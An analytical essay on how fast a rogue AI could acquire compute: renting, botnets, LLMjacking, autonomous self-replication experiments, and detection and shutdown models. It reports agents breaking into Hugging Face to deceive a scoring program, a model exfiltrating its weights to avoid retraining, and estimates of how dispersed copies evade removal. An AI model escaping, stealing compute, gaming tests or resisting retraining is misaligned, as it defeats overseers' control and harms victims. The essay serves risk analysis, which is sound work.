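One participant in an online discussion of takeoff speeds thought a government could provide a much larger increase. They imagined an AI in 2030 that ran acceptably on $100 million of cloud hardware. A large government could raise at least $100 billion to rent more hardware or build it quickly, which would multiply the AI's compute by a thousand. Programmers might also make the software a thousand times more efficient in about two years. Together, the two gains would amount to a millionfold increase, even if the AI never improved itself.

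Another participant asked why the developers would not have made the software efficient before the AI reached human level. The first participant replied that programmers often get a program working before they make it fast, but did not guarantee that a thousandfold gain would remain.

The hardware half of the argument is easier to test. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $100 billion would rent 4.6 million H100s for a year, or almost 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. But an order of that size would raise the price. The table applies the price formula from the earlier rental example to different spending periods, again assuming that 2.65 million H100-equivalents are on offer.

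| Spending period | H100-equivalents at $2.50 an hour | H100-equivalents after the price rises | New hourly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18.5 million | 1.8 million | $25 |
| 1 year | 4.6 million | 1.3 million | $9 |
| 3 years | 1.5 million | 0.8 million | $5 |

Spending the money four times as fast yields only about 45% more machines, because most of the extra money goes to outbidding other customers. The estimate in the three-year row is too low because it leaves out growth in the world's supply. A government could avoid the bidding by ordering companies to hand over their machines, but then the companies would not be supplying them willingly.

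At $25,000 per H100, $100 million buys 4,000 chips. Adding 1.3 million more would multiply the AI's compute by over 300, which is less than the thousandfold increase in the argument but still very large. For a developer with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the same addition would multiply compute by about 1.7, so this argument, like Yudkowsky's, depends on the AI starting with little compute.

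Companies as well as governments can now raise $100 billion. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX alone are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and Goldman (2026) reported that big technology companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. A government that wanted to help one AI system would have to compete for computing power with companies that are already buying it.

### Rivals, electricity and lenders

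Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but still rents additional capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Anthropic depends for compute on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and may put their own needs first.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what it costs to get compute quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). To keep up, Anthropic took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that the company spent 58 cents on compute for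 each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second.

New data centres need electricity as well as chips, and a site can wait for a connection after its equipment is in place. At Colossus 1, a third substation looked finished in September 2025 but did not appear to be connected to the building. Politics can also cause delays. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November 2026 election for governor of Texas, had campaigned for a pause in approvals of new data centres, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Deutsche Bank analysts warned that SpaceX's projects in the state might run late.

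Lenders are still providing a great deal of money. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that the AI-related bonds of the largest cloud companies would more than double that year to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. The Bank warned that borrowing on this scale made the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. It put the same companies' potential exposure, including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy, at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

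Smaller suppliers seem to be having more trouble. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centres, though SpaceX competes with those companies, so he had an interest in saying so. Anthropic's filings also suggest that suppliers may have trouble. Of its roughly $895 billion in commitments of all kinds, about $214 billion either can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, buildings or official approval. One $34.9 billion deal ends if the supplier fails to secure the lease on its site. An AI whose backers had contracted for an enormous amount of compute might therefore receive much less, or receive it years late.

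### Consent, informed or not

People who supply machines can also take them back. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract includes such a right. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that run to January and March 2027. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could use this termination clause to demand two or three times the price if compute became scarcer. Ninety days is a short time for a company to find hundreds of thousands of GPUs elsewhere, but a takeoff lasting a few weeks would finish before the notice period ended.

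People have willingly and openly supplied far more computing power than any small project could rent from its own earnings. This supports the original claim less than the amounts suggest, because most of the machines go to developers that already have a great many, and they arrive only as fast as the industry can supply them. An AI's computing power could grow many times over within days only if a developer moved its own chips to it.

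Although people can refuse to supply computing power, Karnofsky argues that they may not know what they are agreeing to. In the appendix to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, simply because it is profitable. If those systems had harmful aims but mostly behaved well, their owners would have no obvious reason to stop adding machines. Even if people deliberately limited human-level AI to a small part of the world's hardware, an AI might recruit a few people to rent servers for what looked like an ordinary trading business.

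People could plausibly supply an AI with computing power willingly, since developers already give their models hundreds of thousands of chips without fully understanding how the models work. This weakens refusal as a safeguard, because a supplier who misunderstands an AI's aims and sees only a good customer has no reason to refuse. But it doesn't make the supply any faster, because the supplier still has to find chips, connect a substation and borrow the money.

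## How much could an AI take by breaking into other people's machines?

An AI that broke into other people's computers wouldn't have to persuade a lender, sign a contract or wait for a new data centre. This was Yudkowsky's first suggestion for how a stalled AI might suddenly gain much more computing power. Criminals have stolen computing power for decades, and their record is a starting point for estimating what an AI could take.

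### Botnets and stolen cloud accounts

Dutch police estimated in 2010 that Bredolab, a botnet they had just shut down, had infected at least 30 million computers over its lifetime, though its operator probably controlled far fewer at any moment. In 2024 the US Justice Department said it had dismantled 911 S5, a botnet of home Windows computers at more than 19 million internet addresses. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, which it said had infected over 10 million cheap Android devices, such as television boxes. These are among the largest botnets on record, but their operators mostly wanted the machines' internet connections, to send spam or relay other criminals' traffic, and had little use for the processors.

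A botnet as large as any on record would have little computing power for its size. Suppose one today contained 30 million ordinary PCs, each a thousandth as fast as an H100. Together they would equal 30,000 H100s, or less than 0.06% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. If one in twenty also had a gaming card a tenth as fast as an H100, the cards would add the equivalent of 150,000 H100s and bring the total to about 0.3%. These speeds are guesses, and most of the PCs could hold only very small models.

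Cloud accounts give a thief better hardware. In 2019 US prosecutors charged a man from Singapore with fraudulently obtaining over $5 million of cloud computing, which he used to mine cryptocurrency between October 2017 and February 2018. For a short time he was one of Amazon's largest cloud customers by data usage. A man in Nebraska later admitted that in 2021 he had cheated two cloud companies out of $3.5 million of computing. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, far less than the computing's list price.

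### LLMjacking

Since then, thieves have found a more profitable use for stolen accounts: LLMjacking, or using stolen credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes the trade. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 for a single day's use. In the most expensive case, a thief made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million.

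That thief was supplying Jet Night, an underground service that sells supposedly unlimited access to the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google's researchers think Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The service has had several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled the keys.

METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to AI models in March and used it for three weeks. They used about $600,000 worth of credits that an AI developer had given METR for free. The extra use did not stand out because METR routinely uses models heavily and nobody was paying for the credits. The key gave access only to models that were already public.

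At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $600,000 would pay for 240,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 476 GPUs continuously for three weeks. The table converts the other thefts the same way, although the two cryptocurrency thieves rented older and different machines.

| Theft | Value | Duration | GPU-hours at $2.50 | GPUs running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud fraud, 2017–2018 | $5 million | About 5 months | 2 million | About 550 |
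| Cloud fraud, 2021 | $3.5 million | About 8 months | 1.4 million | About 240 |
| METR's key, 2026 | $600,000 | 3 weeks | 240,000 | 476 |
| LLMjacking, 2026 | $100,000 | 1 day | 40,000 | 1,667 |
| LLMjacking for Jet Night, 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | 400,000 | 50,000 |

The figures in the last three rows are too high, because the price of tokens includes the seller's profit and other costs. If the seller spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, whoever stole METR's key used at most 140,000 GPU-hours. Even 240,000 GPU-hours is less than a minute's work for the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026.

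In the more impressive Jet Night case, one thief may have used the equivalent of tens of thousands of GPUs, or up to 0.1% of the world's AI compute, for a few hours. Because a cloud service spreads its customers' requests over a huge number of machines, a thief with a single stolen key can briefly get far more computing power than by breaking into servers one at a time.

However, the thief received only the models' answers and never controlled the machines. An AI with a stolen key could use it to ask another model for help. If the key was for its own developer's service, it could run more copies of itself without moving any weights. But those copies would run on the developer's machines, and they couldn't modify themselves or train a successor. To do either, an AI would need an account that lets it run its own software on rented GPUs. Google's researchers say some LLMjackers use stolen accounts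 to set up GPU machines, but the largest bills in their report came from buying tokens.

### Palisade's replication experiment

To use a stolen server, an AI has to copy a model onto it and start the model running. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI agents could break in and do this without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In the main experiment, the agent and its target were in two isolated software environments on one GPU server. The target ran a web application that the researchers had deliberately built with a flaw.

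The researchers used flaws from four common classes: hash bypass, server-side template injection, SQL injection and broken access control. They gave the agent a single instruction at the start. The agent had to copy the model's weights, the program that runs the model, and the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests.

Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, because their developers keep the weights on their own servers, so Air and colleagues had them copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen models copied their own weights. All results in this table are for the first target, which had the hash-bypass flaw.

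| Agent | Model it copied | Successes when it did not refuse | Success rate | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
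| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The rate that leaves out refusals is a better estimate of what a model can do, while the refusals give some information about what it is willing to do when asked. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Refusals are weak protection here, because the Qwen models' willingness depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse.

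With only 36 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and from 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The difference between Claude generations is too large to be chance. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but copied the weights in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.6 broke in about as reliably and was much better at installation. For weak targets, breaking in was therefore already easier in 2025 than installing a working model.

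### A chain of copies

A copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by starting Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on servers that earlier runs had taken over. It succeeded in 9% of second-stage runs and 6% of third-stage runs, which used different flaws. If each stage allowed only one attempt, success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% would produce about one complete chain in a thousand. A real attacker could try again after a failure.

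The researchers also ran a chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American one, copied itself there and started the copy, which then did the same to the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and no person intervened. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the test. The researchers had prepared the targets, and one successful chain doesn't show how often others would succeed.

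Palisade also simulated what would happen if the copies kept spreading, and got about 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That is one doubling every 53 minutes, almost exactly the pace of the real chain. The simulation assumed that the copies would never run out of targets, and that the targets were as weak as those in the experiment and already known to the attacker, so 13,000 is an upper limit under those conditions.

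Failed attempts alone could reduce it enormously. If every copy makes one attempt per cycle and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of copies after *n* cycles is

*N* = (1 + *p*)ⁿ

Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. The table shows the expected number of copies after twelve hours, starting from one copy, for replication cycles of 54 and 30 minutes.

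| Success rate per attempt | 54 minutes per cycle | 30 minutes per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 17 million |
| 81% | 2,700 | 1.5 million |
| 33% | 46 | 1,000 |
| 19% | 10 | 65 |
| 6% | 2 | 4 |

Reaching 13,000 copies at the pace of the real chain would require almost every attempt to succeed. At 30 minutes per copy, a success rate of about 50% would be enough. No model in the experiment could have sustained an 81% success rate, because Opus 4.6 left behind copies of Qwen, which succeeded much less often than Opus did.

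The supply of targets also limits growth. If only 1,000 reachable servers had suitable GPUs and a flaw the AI could exploit, copies that doubled every 53 minutes would fill them in less than nine hours, and growth would stop. Without such a limit, twelve hours of doubling at that rate would turn 13,000 copies into 169 million, far more than the world's AI chips could run. Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory, and they did not test whether their agents could find any. The experiment's targets also each had a single flaw, lacked the protective systems that companies normally add, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

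Even the 13,000 copies would have little computing power between them. If each ran on one A100, as most copies in the real chain did, they would have about 4,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.01% of the world's AI compute. At the prices Air and colleagues give, an AI could rent 13,000 A100s for $13,000 to $26,000 an hour, if it could find that many for rent. Such a spread would be dangerous mainly because thousands of separate copies would be hard to shut down, and much less because of how fast they could improve themselves.

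The copies would also be small models. The Qwen3.5-122B-A10B files take up about 119 gigabytes, and Qwen3.6-27B fits on a good gaming graphics card when compressed. An AI would have to take over a group of linked servers to start even one copy of a leading model.

### What earlier tests measured

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already shown that AI agents could copy themselves when they did not need to break in. Their 2025 study reported that 11 of the 32 systems tested could do this, including one with only 14 billion parameters. Air and colleagues report that an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts. That is more than twice the rate of the newer Qwen3.6-27B in the Palisade experiment, where the agent also had to break in.

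The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, divided the problem into smaller tasks in a 2025 test called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, taking a model's weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a pass rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted.

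These rates overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because the institute gave each model ten attempts and counted one success as enough. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Ten attempts may be realistic for an AI that can fail without consequences, but less so for one whose first failure could alert its victim or get it shut down by its developer. The models did well at setting up cloud machines and poorly at passing identity checks, which would matter to an AI trying to rent hardware openly.

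Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which the institute said that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute also said it had seen no model try to replicate itself spontaneously during its tests.

| Test | What the agents had to do | Important things it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025 | Copy a model to a place they could already reach | Breaking in |
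| RepliBench, 2025 | Complete separate tasks that replication would require | Doing all the tasks in sequence |
| Palisade, 2026 | Break in, copy a model, start it and sometimes continue | Finding targets, getting past ordinary defences, keeping the machines |

Developers have released several stronger generations of models since Opus 4.6, so these test results probably underestimate what the best current models could do against the same targets.

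The researchers in the Palisade experiment told the agents to replicate, so none of this shows that a model would do so on its own initiative. Other studies give some evidence about whether it would. In one, cited by Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and the researchers put them under operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took an apparent opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Researchers designed these artificial situations to provoke the behaviour, so the results show that a model can develop the inclination but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

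### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents first got onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

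*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private collections of code. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed.

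Hugging Face was a much harder target than Palisade's web applications. It had real defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in its software. They also had more help from other agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages at OpenAI's request and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

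The agents were trying to pass a test in which each task required them to obtain a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program. They had quickly found a way to produce the text without solving the tasks as intended, but they expected the scoring program to reject text obtained this way. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program didn't make the check they expected.

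The agents apparently did not use Hugging Face's servers to run AI. OpenAI describes them executing commands, collecting credentials and copying data there, and mentions no AI model running on the captured machines. That doesn't prove that no agent tried to run one. The agents did start new containers, which are self-contained packages of software, in clusters connected to the ones they had entered. This suggests that they could have started a model if the hardware was suitable. The 41 servers processed datasets for Hugging Face's website, a job that doesn't normally need powerful GPUs, so they may have been poorly suited to running a large model.

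OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately, each on its own task with its own computing allowance. By leaving messages for each other, the agents combined their work and effectively pooled the computing power of hundreds of separate runs, without having to steal any machines.

The agents also broke into OpenAI itself, gaining administrator access on 19 July to a research cluster that supported the virtual computers used in the tests. An AI that did this to get more compute would have advantages over one that had escaped. Its weights would already be in the same building or nearby, and the machines would have fast connections and include the kind of hardware that runs such models. If its developer had restricted it to a small part of the company's machines, taking over the rest could multiply its compute hundreds of times, just as if managers had reassigned them. That would be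 a much larger gain than 41 servers at Hugging Face. But administrator access to one cluster is far from control of a company's whole fleet, and OpenAI does not report that the agents tried to obtain more GPUs.

OpenAI later used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate what its agents had done, according to Fortune (2026). That probably cost about $7 million, and it was more than 12 times as much computing as the thieves obtained with METR's key.

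The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break into other people's machines, but it is harder to tell from it how inclined they are to do so. OpenAI had chosen the goal of passing the test, and the agents chose to attack another company to achieve it. Some of them recognised that this was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. These agents did not look for extra computing power, but an agent that needed more for its task might do so in the same way.

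The agents were also unusually persistent. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep going, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A model that gives up sooner, or has a permitted way to report that a task is impossible, might never have reached Hugging Face. But Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios.

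### Perplexity and the people who want AI access

In the autumn of 2026, somebody directed an AI agent to get access to AI computing. The agent spent two weeks trying to get credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company, for Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers use models from several developers. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Perplexity's own account of the attack, in which the company concluded that "Our security controls held". The agent did not obtain any credentials, internal data or customer data from Perplexity.

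The attempt was large for a single operator. At its peak, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. In one of the operator's campaigns, a single AI worker created 276 further tasks for itself over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once. Perplexity's investigators found that the agent had abandoned an approach as a dead end 37 times, and that it later returned to 19 of these dead ends and started something new from them.

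Perplexity also found evidence that the agent had attacked other companies, and warned two of them. At one, the agent took administrative control of a customer's workspace. Markovic reports that the agent stole secrets from both companies, but does not report that it gained access to any AI models through them.

METR had encountered similar attackers in May. The attackers used AI agents heavily and may have been looking for access to leading models, but METR found no sign that they obtained anything that was not already public.

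These attacks show how an AI might help steal compute without seeking any for itself. A criminal who can sell stolen access for $60 a month has enough motive, and the agent only has to follow instructions. Most of the access would then go to the criminal's customers. The theft would lead to self-improvement only if the operator wanted it to or the agent kept some of the access.

### How much theft would one per cent take?

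One per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. To get that much, an AI would need to take over about 66,000 servers with eight H100s each. That is about 1,600 times as many machines as OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face.

Stolen accounts would work faster. If each provided as much computing as the Jet Night theft, the AI would need 11 at once. That theft lasted less than eight hours, so if the others were as short, the AI would need over 30 new victims of that size every day. It would also have to find services with that much spare capacity, and most of the world's AI chips already have customers. If each account provided $100,000 of computing a day, the AI would need about 320 at once.

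The AI could instead try to capture a few very large data centres. Two the size of Colossus 1 would provide just over one per cent, and their fast networks would suit training a successor. But the owner of such a site normally runs it at full capacity, and could hardly overlook losing a cluster that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Smaller thefts are easier to miss, as METR's experience showed, but they provide much less computing power.

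A small theft could still matter a lot to an AI that starts with almost no compute. If an escaped copy running on the equivalent of two or three H100s took over 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, it would multiply its compute by about 3,000. Those 8,000 H100s would be about 0.015% of the world's AI compute, and renting that many would cost $480,000 a day.

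## How soon would it be noticed, and could it be cut off?

An AI that took control of 1,000 servers would keep them only until somebody noticed and removed it. It could do very little with them in an hour, but could finish a training run in three months. The amount an AI gains from outside compute therefore depends on how long it can hold the machines as well as how many it gets.

### What the owners would see

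If an AI takes over an idle GPU, the GPU starts to use more electricity, and if it takes over a busy one, the owner's work slows down. At OpenAI's ratio of electricity to chips, a server with eight H100s uses almost nine kilowatts, about as much as seven American homes. One per cent of the world's AI compute would use about 580 megawatts, more than half the output of a large power station.

But the electricity is worth much less than the computing. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running that server costs about $21 a day, while renting it would cost $480. A company that owns its servers could overlook the extra $21, but a cloud customer whose account an intruder is using would be billed the full $480. How quickly the customer reacts depends on who reads the bill and when. The Jet Night thief ran up almost $1 million in under eight hours, and METR's stolen key worked for three weeks.

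Copying a large model also produces a lot of network traffic. A 5-terabyte model would fill a one-gigabit connection for 11 hours. A small company would be likely to notice this, but a data centre that moves far more data every day could easily miss it. Training across several sites produces traffic for as long as it continues. Even with the 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, each update to a model with 671 billion parameters would be about 18 gigabytes. Independent copies exchange little except text, so they are easier to detect from their processor use than from their traffic.

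These signs don't help much if the AI rents its machines, because the cloud company expects paying customers to use them heavily and earns more when they do. To detect the AI, the company would have to ask who the customer is, where the money comes from or what the machines are doing.

### How long intruders stay

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for spying and for cases in which North Koreans got remote IT jobs under false identities. Some intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM malware lasted almost 400 days.

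Discovery took much longer a decade ago. The median time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 by 2023, according to a summary on Fixed Intel. Mandiant (2026) attributes the recent rise largely to attackers who stayed inside devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring.

These figures are an imperfect guide to how soon an owner would find an AI. Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the true typical time may be longer. Many criminals also want their victims to notice them so that they can demand a ransom. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard from outsiders in 34%, and the attackers presumably announced themselves in most of the rest.

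On the other hand, an AI that wants computing power has to use the processors, while a spy can stay quiet by copying only a few documents a week. The devices where intruders stayed longest would also be of little use to an AI. Kutscher notes that they have minimal storage and can't run ordinary security software, and a device that small could not run a large language model. The 400-day cases show how long a quiet intruder can last on a machine that few people watch, but a busy GPU server is expensive, so its owner has good reason to check what it is doing.

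### A simple alarm model

Suppose that an AI holds *n* separate sites for *t* days, and that each site has the same independent chance *p* of raising an alarm on any day. The chance that none of them does is

chance of no alarm = (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p*, the chance that a given site is noticed on a given day, is 0.1%, a single site has a 97% chance of staying unnoticed for 30 days. The chance that 100 sites all stay unnoticed for that long is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For 1,000 sites it is about one in ten trillion.

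Assuming a 0.1% daily chance of detection favors the AI, because it implies that half of all intrusions would go undetected for more than 693 days. Mandiant's overall median is 14 days, which corresponds to a constant daily chance of 4.8%. Its median for spying is 122 days, which corresponds to 0.57%.

| Daily chance of an alarm at each site | Median time to discovery | No alarm from 10 sites in 30 days | No alarm from 100 sites in 30 days | Sites left out of 100 if each owner removes the AI alone |
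|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 days | 74% | 5% | 97 |
| 0.57% | 122 days | 18% | 1 in 25 million | 84 |
| 4.8% | 14 days | 1 in 3 million | Practically zero | 23 |

The last column drops the assumption that the AI loses every site after one alarm. An owner who finds a strange program may mistake it for a cryptocurrency miner, erase the server and tell nobody. Even at the lowest rate, an AI with 100 sites would almost certainly set off an alarm within a month, but if each alarm removed only the site where it was raised, the AI would still have 97 sites at the end.

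To stay the same size, the AI would have to replace the sites it lost. If it held 66,000 servers, enough for one per cent of the world's AI compute, and each counted as a separate site, it would lose 66 a day at the lowest rate and about 3,200 a day at the highest. At the highest rate, the number of new servers it needed each day would be roughly 78 times the number OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face.

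Sites are often not independent, either. An AI might have entered all of them through the same flaw, paid for them from the same account or rented them from the same company. Anyone who discovers this common factor can find the other sites. If each alarm has a chance *c* of leading to that discovery, the chance that nobody makes it becomes (1 − *pc*)^(*nt*). With *p* at 0.1% and *c* at 20%, 100 sites would have a 55% chance of going 30 days without the discovery, and 1,000 sites would have about a 0.25% chance. A large collection of machines is therefore much more likely to be lost all at once than a small one, which may lose an occasional machine and keep running.

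Investigators need records to trace one break-in to others, and many companies delete them after 90 days. Kutscher warns that a company that discovers an intrusion 400 days after it began may not be able to tell how the attacker got in or how far the intrusion spread. In the model, this corresponds to a low value of *c*.

Fast growth can also leave little time for detection. At the end of Palisade's twelve-hour simulation, most of the 13,000 copies would be less than two hours old, and together they would have run for only about 690 machine-days. If each copy had a 0.1% chance per day of setting off an alarm, there would still be a 50% chance that none had done so. If the daily chance were 4.8%, the probability of an alarm would reach 50% after about seven hours, when there were about 260 copies.

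The real alarm would probably come sooner, because a server that suddenly jumps to full capacity is most noticeable at the start. Somebody would still have to investigate, and if that took five hours, the 260 copies could grow to 13,000 in the meantime, provided they did not run out of weak targets. Defenders already have little time to respond to human criminals. Kutscher reports that the median delay between a break-in and its handover to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so a minor warning may come only moments before a serious attack.

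### Could anyone shut it down?

Defenders could notice strange activity without knowing what caused it. In *Infinite Potential*, RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes an exercise it ran in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping an international response. A government that mistook the AI for a foreign intelligence service might threaten the wrong country while the AI kept its machines.

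METR's 2024 analysis, which also produced its fraud estimate, considered the later stage, when an AI already has many machines. It judged that authorities would find it impractical to shut down agents running on dispersed, hidden clusters. They would have to find and close each cluster separately. This is the case in which every owner acts alone, and here the model supports METR's judgment. If sites were detected at the same rate as spying, 84 of 100 would survive a month.

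*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how organisations manage AI agents. Each organisation controls its own agents, and nobody has authority over all the places where a copy might run. If an agent copied itself and obtained compute, the organisation that deployed it might believe it had switched everything off while other copies kept running. The paper places this problem at the limit of what deploying organisations can address. It focuses on who has the authority to act and doesn't estimate how many copies would survive if cloud companies and governments cooperated.

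Participants in an online debate about self-copying AIs disagreed over how easily people could deny the AIs compute. One expected crime to be hard to stop but thought it would be relatively easy to stop an AI from paying for machines. The same participant argued that the more copies there were to do useful work, the easier they would be to detect and shut down.

Another participant replied that these AIs would have vast amounts of fairly skilled labour, an advantage no human criminal group has had. They also doubted that legitimate compute would be easy to lock down. The authorities would have to stop suspicious customers from buying or renting ordinary servers with eight H100s, which many small businesses use. Renting one for $480 a day would not stand out. But the participant conceded that the weights of a leading model might take up 5 terabytes, too much for one of these servers.

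That concession matters because a single copy would need ten or twelve linked servers, which would cost $5,000 to $6,000 a day. A customer who wants a linked group is easier to pick out than one who wants a single server, and fewer providers offer linked groups. The difficulty of policing small rentals therefore applies mainly to smaller models, which are less capable.

The participants were partly answering different questions. Finding every copy might be very difficult, and the participant who defended the AIs' prospects thought so, but he or she agreed that the world could limit the AIs' scale and deny them most of the supply of computing power. This is plausible because a few companies own much of that supply. If only the five companies with the most AI compute kept the AI out, and their share had not changed since 2025, about 15 million H100-equivalents would remain elsewhere at the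 end of 2026.

An AI denied 99% of the world's compute could still have up to 530,000 H100-equivalents. Limiting it to 8,000 H100s, the number in 1,000 stolen servers, would require denying it 99.985%. An AI with 8,000 H100s could do serious damage, for example by attacking computer systems. But it would have only about a hundredth of the compute that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, so it would probably not outpace the leading developers. Limiting an AI's compute could therefore prevent a rapid takeoff even if the AI remained dangerous.

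### Identity checks and remote access

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to find out whether a customer is acting for an AI. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, partly to prevent malicious use of AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.) The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but later accounts of American controls on cloud computing don't mention the rule being completed. Even if completed, the rule would have covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to an AI that used an American company as its front.

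In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, and a provider might hesitate to report a customer that pays well.

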